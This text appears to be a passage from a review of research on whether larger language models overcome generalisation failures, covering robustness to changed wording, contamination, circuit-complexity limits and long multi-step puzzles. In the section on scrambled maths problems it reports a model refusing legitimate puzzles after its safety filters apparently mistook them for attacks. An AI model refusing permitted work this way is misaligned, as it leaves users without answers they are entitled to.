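Sutton blames the training objective. He argues that a model trained to predict what a person would say learns to imitate beings that have a world model without acquiring one, and has no goal that would make one answer better than another. The argument about goals applies less to models that have since had reinforcement learning, as Patel objected and Sutton partly granted for mathematical proof. Sutton also doubts the tests, because possible contamination makes it hard to tell whether a correct answer required generalisation.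 This makes success on the tests weaker evidence for scaling, but it doesn't show that the models lack a component.

### Where the camps part

- Changed wording and appearance: whether models lose accuracy when a familiar task looks different, and whether the loss shrinks as their general performance rises.
- Length and structure: whether training produces rules that hold for problems longer than the examples or put together differently, as Marcus doubts.
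- New tasks: whether success on tasks absent from the training data shows an ability to learn, and whether it extends beyond tasks with checkable answers.
- Attackers: whether larger models and longer reasoning reduce adversarial fragility, or whether the geometry of large inputs keeps it in place.
- Grounding: whether text, or text with images, is enough to connect words to things and to produce a world model that predicts the results of actions.
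- Credit: when a system overcomes an old failure, whether the cause was more compute, data or training, or a component that critics had said was missing.

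## Familiar tasks in an unfamiliar form

Models sometimes fail at a task they normally manage because its form has changed, even though the right answer has not. For example, a photograph may show a chair from an odd angle, or a question may contain a spelling mistake. Supporters of scaling and critics such as Marcus both accept that this happens. If scaling works, such errors should become rarer as models improve, but Marcus expects models to keep struggling with unusual inputs even with more data.

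The trend is hard to measure because a better model is usually more accurate on both ordinary and altered inputs. Higher accuracy on altered inputs therefore does not by itself show that the model handles the alteration any better. Researchers working on image classifiers found a way to separate this general improvement from gains in robustness.

### Photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that was long the standard test for image classifiers. ImageNetV2 is a later test set with the same categories but new photographs, which researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. ObjectNet, another later test set, uses different pictures that show objects in a wide variety of scenes, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's.

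In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 classifiers on these and other tests. All 78 classifiers with ordinary training did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and its accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well.

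To show why the raw accuracies can mislead, Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% on the new pictures and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The more accurate model still gets more of the new pictures right, but it has lost 14 points and the other only 5. They therefore define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts for a standard accuracy of x. Suppose the trend predicts a shifted accuracy of 68% for a model that scores 80% on the standard test, and 80% for one that scores 90%. If the first model scores 75% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points. If the second scores 76%, its effective robustness is 76 − 80 = −4 points. A model on the trend line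 has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

By this measure, almost nothing researchers had tried by 2020 worked. Methods that protected classifiers against artificial noise did little for new photographs. Only larger and more diverse training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points and one trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, while one trained on 300 million images from Google lost 0.2. Taori and colleagues saw diminishing returns from bigger datasets and thought progress would probably need new algorithmic ideas.

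A much larger gain came within a year. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million web images and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels. Its developers, Radford and colleagues, compared it with ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 against ResNet-101's 64.3%, and 72.3% on ObjectNet against 32.6%. If ResNet-101 was on the trend line, CLIP's effective robustness was about 6 points on ImageNetV2 and 40 on ObjectNet.

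Researchers then disagreed about the cause. Fang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the diversity of the training images explained nearly all of the gain, and that the captions and the number of images contributed little. The rival explanation is that the web already contains images like those in the tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found examples of the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression damage that an older robustness test, ImageNet-C, had added to photographs. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that tests based on image style, such as sketches, overlap with LAION-400M.

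To measure how much this matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the images most similar to the tests. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near copies could not be the whole explanation. In a later study, they removed whole styles from the training data and concluded that examples in the same style as the test accounted for a significant part of CLIP's success.

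The two explanations overlap, because diverse data help partly by including more of what a test will contain. Their predictions differ only for images unlike anything on the web. If diverse data teach a model something general about objects, it should do well on those images too.

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test this. They applied six artificial distortions to photographs, each at five strengths. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION's images, while ImageNet-C is only about 40 from them. The researchers tested 58 classifiers, the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose among 16 categories.

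Models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C and differed more from one another, but the best of them matched or beat the best people. This counts against the idea that recognising objects under strange conditions requires a uniquely human ability. But the models varied widely, so training on web images does not guarantee the ability. Li and colleagues, however, made the strongest distortions so severe that either the people or a typical classifier could only guess. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current vision-language models.

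### The Alice problem and other changed numbers

A simple way to change a text problem without changing its difficulty is to use different small numbers. Suppose Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He shares Alice's 6 sisters and has Alice herself, so the answer is 7. In general, the answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, and the number of brothers is irrelevant.

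In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave language models four versions of this problem, each at least 30 times. The versions differ in their numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, neither of which should matter much. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

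Three control problems narrow down the cause. They describe the same family but ask how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The question about girls requires the same sum as the original, the number of sisters plus one. Models that almost always failed the original did well on the controls, whatever numbers the problem used. So they could read the numbers, add one and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they did not reliably count Alice among her brother's sisters. Why the numbers affect that step remains unexplained.

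Models trained to write long chains of thought did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, though its accuracy still depended strongly on the numbers in the problem. Across that version and two harder ones, the largest conventional models stayed below 20%, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied only slightly. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also reports that reasoning models with 32 billion parameters far outperformed the largest conventional models on such problems, but the accuracy of those trained to imitate another model's written reasoning still fluctuated when only the numbers changed.

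High scores on harder tests did not guarantee success on these easier problems. One model built to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 0.3% of those about Alice's friends. The study's problems all belong to one narrow family, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. The study appeared in January 2026 and does not cover later models. Its results show that very large amounts of pretraining did not remove the failure, but training in reasoning reduced it.

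GSM-Symbolic applied the same idea to a wider range of problems. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic stories, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied from one set of values to another and tended to fall when the numbers changed. In a further variant they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. (An opponent who searches for the most damaging irrelevant sentence sets a harder test.)

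Nezhurina and colleagues do not think that GSM-Symbolic showed a breakdown in strong models, noting that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the changed numbers well. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to newer models. It derived a formula from each problem, replaced the numbers with other small ones, and recomputed the answer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two sets of shorter and more regular problems, most results stayed near or above 98%.

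The larger losses probably overstate the effect of the numbers. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly, and some of those answers were lucky. A model with a 95% chance of solving each problem would score 100% on the selected originals and about 95% on the altered versions, even if the numbers made no difference. In addition, software wrote the new problems, so any mistakes that the filtering missed would count as errors by the model. Such mistakes are more likely in long stories than in short ones. But luck would explain a loss of 26 points only if the models were much less reliable on the original problems than their GSM8K scores suggest.

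### Typos, padding and scrambled text

The broadest recent test of harmless changes is *Brittlebench*, in which a group at Meta altered the questions in eight existing tests, six of them multiple-choice (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). Some changes affected words, for example through typos, extra spaces or the deletion of short function words. Others padded the question with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased it. The group checked samples of the altered questions with a language model and, for the riskiest changes, with human experts. All the crucial information was still there in 99.8% of the cases.

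The table gives the average loss in percentage points on the six multiple-choice tests, under the most damaging change of each type.

| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
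| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure from Romanou and colleagues, an average loss of up to about 21%, therefore reflects small models more than leading ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama loses half as much from padding as the 8-billion-parameter one, and about a third as much from added context. Losses from altered words shrink less. The larger Llama loses 7.1 points instead of 9.4, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, still loses 6.5. A single figure for "brittleness" hides how the trend depends on the type of change. The small losses from paraphrases may be misleading, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

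A single change of this kind also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though often only slightly. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order, was around 0.9 after the mildest changes but below 0.7 after padding with quotation marks or line breaks. When two models have similar scores, an arbitrary choice of format can determine which one looks better.

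*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes far more drastic changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The 13 alterations include reversing the order of the words, interleaving two problems letter by letter, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each alteration is reversible, and in all but the simplest case the prompt explains the rule in plain English, so a model can reconstruct the original problem before solving it.

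GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models with 7 and 30 billion parameters lost 53% and 47%, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. These refusals are still failures for the user, but they don't show whether the model could have solved the problems.

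The open models performed fairly well when the alteration replaced whole words and worst when it broke words into single characters. This is consistent with how text is tokenized, since a familiar word is usually one or two tokens, while a scrambled one becomes several fragments that rarely occur together in training data. Accuracy also varied with the direction of the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran across the grid, alternately left to right and right to left, and 65% when it ran alternately down and up the columns. Qwen 3, the open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Part of the loss may come from a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, since a model that uses many tokens on decoding has fewer left for the mathematics.

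GPT-5.4 with long reasoning thus loses less from severely scrambled text than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning loses from typos. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that inference-time compute matters a great deal. A model that reasons at length can first restore the familiar form and then solve the problem. But reasoning doesn't always help much. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 write a chain of thought, its accuracy rose, but its average loss from altered words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

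### Stable averages and unstable answers

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether better models are more robust. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and the amount of noise in the text. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

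Across models and datasets, average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, they were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer 24 times for 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness will largely improve as models master more tasks, and that researchers could spend less effort on it separately.

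The study compares these results with a baseline in which every answer has the same independent chance of being right. At 97% accuracy, the chance of 24 correct answers in a row is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, so the models did far better. But the baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always got the same 97 out of 100 questions right and the other three wrong would be perfectly consistent. The study also found that on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-OSS 120B was robust on 78% of questions and GPT-OSS 20B on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

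Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of each question and left the question itself unchanged. Because a model can give different answers to the same input by chance, they asked each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without, then subtracted the amount of change that chance alone would produce. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, for models with reasoning switched off.

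| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Change in average accuracy (points) | Average size of change per question (points) | Loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Average accuracy hardly changes in most cases because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in different models had an average correlation of zero, so knowing which questions one model loses doesn't help predict which ones another will lose. Adding even ten tokens of nonsense produced measurable changes. Real web pages and earlier, unrelated questions had similar effects, which matters for software agents that work with long files and search results.

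Both findings can be true, partly because a model's accuracy limits how many of its answers can switch between right and wrong. Suppose its accuracy is a before a change of form and b after it. The answers it loses are all wrong afterwards, so their share cannot exceed 1 − b, and the answers it gains were all wrong beforehand, so their share cannot exceed 1 − a. If accuracy is 80% both times, up to 40% of the answers could switch without affecting the average. If accuracy is 97% both times, at most 6% could. The possible instability therefore shrinks as a model masters a task, much as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found. On harder questions, many answers can still switch, and the average doesn't show how many do.

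The studies also compare different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare datasets and find that models are more consistent on easy ones than on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues also follow a model through its training on a single dataset, where greater skill sometimes came with greater instability. Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on the older MMLU questions, against 58.5% for the original, but it was less stable. Its average change per question was 8.4 points, compared with 6.7 for the original, and its loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5.

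Reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In GPT-5.4, even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced the instability and brought the model close to GPT-5.5. Raising the setting from medium to high did not further reduce the losses on the worst-hit questions. By then the model made almost no calculation mistakes, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Asking GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to work step by step cut its loss on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, the loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6 points, presumably because a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a fact it only partly remembers.

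### Contamination as a rival explanation

A model that has memorised a published question will do well on the original and worse on an altered copy. The drop may reflect only an inflated original score rather than brittleness, because the model may solve the altered problem about as well as it solves any new problem of that kind.

The Alice problem may be an example of leaked questions raising a model's score. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June. Claude almost perfectly solved the original and a copy with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version with both. To test whether leaked questions could cause this, Nezhurina and colleagues trained the small Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on the original rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still failed the version with both Alice and Bob.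 The experiment shows that leakage could produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude, since a month left little time for the new problem to get into the training data before Claude's release.

More direct evidence comes from riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and edited each one to remove the trick. In one of them, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the edited ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the edited riddles involved inventing a trick.

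Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Memory therefore inflated the original score and also interfered with new problems that looked similar. Unlike harmless changes of form, these edits change the right answer, so they test whether a model notices a change that matters.

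Contamination can also make a model look robust. IMDB and BoolQ are old public datasets, and a model that has seen their questions and answers may recognise a question however it is worded. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because they would expect a model that had memorised the exact text to do best with one particular wording, and no wording was consistently best. This rules out memory that depends on exact wording, but the models could still have memorised the content. The tasks on which models look most robust are also among those they have had the most opportunity to memorise.

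The flips under meaningless text are much harder to explain by contamination. Zhang and colleagues did not alter the questions, so anything a model remembered about them should have helped it equally with and without the random letters. Memory also doesn't obviously explain why the letters improved some answers. These flips are probably the clearest evidence of a form of brittleness separate from contamination.

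### How people do under the same changes

Few of these studies tested people, although calling a change harmless implies that people would cope with it. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the Alice problem as easy for adults and arguably for children, and Golikov and colleagues consider their scrambled texts trivial for a person with pen and paper, but neither group tested anyone. The experts who worked with Romanou and colleagues judged whether the altered questions were still answerable, which doesn't measure how well people answer them. People may well make a few more mistakes when a question lacks its function words, so without a human score we can't tell how much of Claude's 6.5-point loss is a defect peculiar to models.

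The riddles are an exception. Fascendini and colleagues gave 100 adults three real and three edited riddles each. The adults solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the edited ones, whereas the models did better on the real ones. People have a habit of their own, taking questions literally, and more than half of their errors on the real riddles came from missing the trick. But they adapted better than the models, using a trick in 63% of their answers to real riddles and 12% of their answers to edited ones, compared with 83% and 50% for the models.

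The comparison favours people in one respect, because they had unlimited time, whereas the models answered without extended reasoning and gave a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted well on most of the edited riddles, so the failure is not inevitable in a language model.

Nobody has run a human version of the experiment with meaningless text. It would be difficult, because a person who sees the same question 40 times remembers it, while a model can start afresh each time. Researchers could give different versions to different people and compare the averages, but averages conceal flips in individual answers.

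### What would settle the point

A convincing test would give models and people the same unpublished questions, each in several harmless versions. It would cover successive models from the same developer, with reasoning switched on and off, and repeat each question often enough to tell whether an answer changed because of the new form or by chance. It would also need some changes of form that developers had never seen, because they can train a model on any change once it becomes a standard test.

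The analysis should compare models on questions where they score equally well on the original versions. Otherwise a newer model could look more stable simply because it started with higher accuracy. This applies the idea behind effective robustness to individual answers. If the scaling view is right, newer models matched for original accuracy will lose fewer of their right answers when the questions are altered, until they lose no more than people do. If the losses levelled off above the human figure while models kept improving at everything else, that would support the view that an ingredient is missing.

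The closest thing to such a comparison so far is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Their accuracy on MMLU-Pro differs by one point, but without reasoning, GPT-5.5 loses 10 points on its worst-hit questions and GPT-5.4 loses 26 on its own. This supports the scaling view if the changes OpenAI made between them were more compute, data or training. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison includes no people and uses published questions.

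## Problems longer or structured differently from the training examples

A child who can add three-digit numbers in columns can add thirty-digit numbers the same way, though with more work and more chances to make a mistake. A model that has learned a procedure should likewise cope with problems longer than its training examples and with familiar steps in a new order, while a model that has learned only patterns matching those examples should fail. One limit on what a transformer can do with such problems has been proven mathematically, and the other questions have to be tested by experiment.

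### What a single pass can compute

The limit comes from comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a class of circuits called TC0. Its gates compute only NOT, AND, OR and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1). The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n². The depth, the longest path from an input to the output, must stay the same however long the input gets. Such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

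A transformer that answers in one pass is similar, because it has a fixed number of layers. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant. Majority gates are necessary because attention averages over all n positions. The proof also assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision, just enough to represent a position in the text.

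Some easy tasks seem to need more depth as they get longer. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. Anyone who follows the swaps one by one can find the ball, but probably no TC0 circuit can do so for every n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give other examples, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The claim that TC0 excludes these tasks assumes, as is widely believed, that TC0 is smaller than the classes containing them. As of August 2026, it was not known whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

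A chain of thought removes the limit because each new token brings another pass through the network. In the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. How much this helps depends on the length of the chain:

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | No problem is known for which this helps |
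| About n | Also the cup game and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. Adding up the past movements gives the machine's current position, and attention can look up what the machine last wrote there. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual normalisation step. They also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

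The limit on a single pass is a gap in the architecture itself. It holds for any weights, so more training data cannot remove it, and adding layers only raises the fixed depth. But the same network can overcome the limit by generating more tokens, so the result gives little support to the view that transformers need replacing.

The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them. Marcus's copying network, for example, could copy every number with the right weights, but training on even numbers alone did not produce those weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the theorems to the behaviour of real trained models is a central challenge.

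*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) broke problems such as multiplication into graphs of elementary steps. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, GPT-4 did worse the deeper the graph was. Yet multiplication is in TC0, so the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass does not explain that failure. GPT-4 also predates models trained to write long chains of thought, and GPT-6 Astra has since proved open mathematical theorems. Those proofs don't show that a model can carry out a long calculation unaided, because a proof checker rejects faulty attempts.

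### Training on known examples

For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained their own models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, on strings of letters, because the training data of commercial models is secret. A typical problem consists of a string and two operations to apply to it, and the chain of thought is the string after the first operation. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

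The models solved 100% of problems with the pairs of operations they had trained on, but 0.01% of problems that combined familiar operations in a new pair. Models trained on four-letter strings solved none of the problems with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model produced a four-letter answer.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But their training data hardly required the models to learn the general procedure. In one experiment, the models were trained on the pairs alphabet–alphabet, alphabet–rotation and rotation–alphabet, then tested on rotation–rotation. Every training problem that began with a rotation continued with an alphabet shift, so a model could ignore the second instruction in those problems and still get every answer right. On the test, the models performed the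 first step correctly every time and then almost always gave a wrong answer. They had made the same kind of reasonable but narrow induction as Marcus's network, which learned "always end in 0".

The models quickly learned the new operations in a further round of training in which examples of the missing kind made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of problems the model knows. A supporter of scaling could reply that a broad training set will contain a few examples of almost everything.

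The experiments also show why a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct procedure. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong.

The study supports its conclusion with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

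Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test contains only lengths that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. So the theorem is consistent with a model failing on new lengths but doesn't imply that it will.

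Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got much better results on a similar task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained open model, to apply five operations to strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. They then tested it on chains of up to nine operations. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

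| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with chain of thought | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps, with chain of thought | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps, with chain of thought | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

A model trained only on three-step problems solved most nine-step problems, provided it wrote out the steps. It also handled new combinations of operations. When Liang and colleagues limited one operation to single-step training examples, the model still solved 67% to 87% of the nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

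Even so, the model trained on three steps had not learned a procedure that works equally well at any length. LeCun's formula (1 − e)ⁿ, applied to steps instead of tokens, gives it an error rate e of about 0.2% per step on three-step problems and 2.5% on nine-step problems. If the rate had stayed at 0.2%, the model would have solved about 98% of the nine-step problems instead of 79%. Adding five-step examples to the training data reduced the per-step error rate on nine-step problems to about 1.1%.

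The format of the chain also mattered. At each step the model restated the current string and the operations still to come. Without this complete record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%, while on three-step problems it fell by only about one point. Liang and colleagues' theory suggests why. They prove that the expected loss on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the expected losses on the individual steps, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. The proof requires each step to contain everything the next one needs. A long problem then becomes a series of short ones, though the sum of the losses can still grow with the length.

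Pretraining alone doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their letter strings, and those models solved only 8.5% and 0.01% of problems with new pairs. After training on problems with two operations, both models solved none of the problems with one operation and almost none with three. The results more likely differ because Liang and colleagues used more varied operations and had the model keep a list of what remained to be done. Since the studies differ in several respects, we can't tell how much each contributed.

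These experiments are better evidence about training data than about large models themselves. Transformers of many sizes learned a narrow rule when the data allowed it, so increasing size alone is unlikely to fix the problem. The experiments can't show how often a commercial model's training data allow such a rule, because web text contains problems of many lengths and structures. The test on Llama and Qwen also doesn't measure what those models could do beforehand, because it trained them on about three million examples of a single narrow kind, enough to make a model treat every problem as one of that kind.

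### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long problems concerns large commercial models and an old puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with n discs stacked on the first in order of size. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the n − 1 discs above it have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go on top of it again. The smallest number of moves M(n) is therefore

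M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They tried each puzzle size 25 times and checked every move with a program. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, reads the published graph as showing Claude's accuracy below 80% at seven discs and close to zero at eight.

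A small, steady error rate could explain part of this. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so if every move had the same chance of being right, each extra disc would roughly square the chance of solving the puzzle. An 80% chance would fall to 64%, 41%, 17% and then 3%. On a graph, that would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model was no worse at any single move. But Claude's drop between seven and eight discs is much steeper than squaring would produce. Claude also sometimes got past 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a steady error rate doesn't predict either.

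Shojaee and colleagues also found that, close to the collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the moves rather than in finding the method.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 discs but not the 8,191 needed for 13. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before that point, but suggests that they cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, several models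 wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. The program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

Apple's revised paper responds to the objection about length. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas an answer that merely stops early should be correct up to where it stops. The researchers also set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time, removing randomness from its output. Its accuracy still collapsed, with one disc fewer than before.

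Lawsen's other objection was correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures. The revised paper drops them and stresses that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude nearly always completed the 31 moves of the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, but managed only about four valid moves in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of the larger river crossings are rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as one would expect of a model that matches patterns.

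In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output limits from affecting the result, they asked for only a few moves of the tower at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four discs onwards. They made few illegal moves but often went back and forth without making progress.

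The length of the answer doesn't easily explain this result, because a player needs little more than the current position to choose each move. Every other move shifts the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction, and between those moves there is only one legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. Any procedure that Gemini had for the puzzle was therefore unreliable even over short stretches.

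On solvable river crossings, however, length alone did not explain Gemini's failures. It did well with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings but follows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are far shorter but few sequences of moves work.

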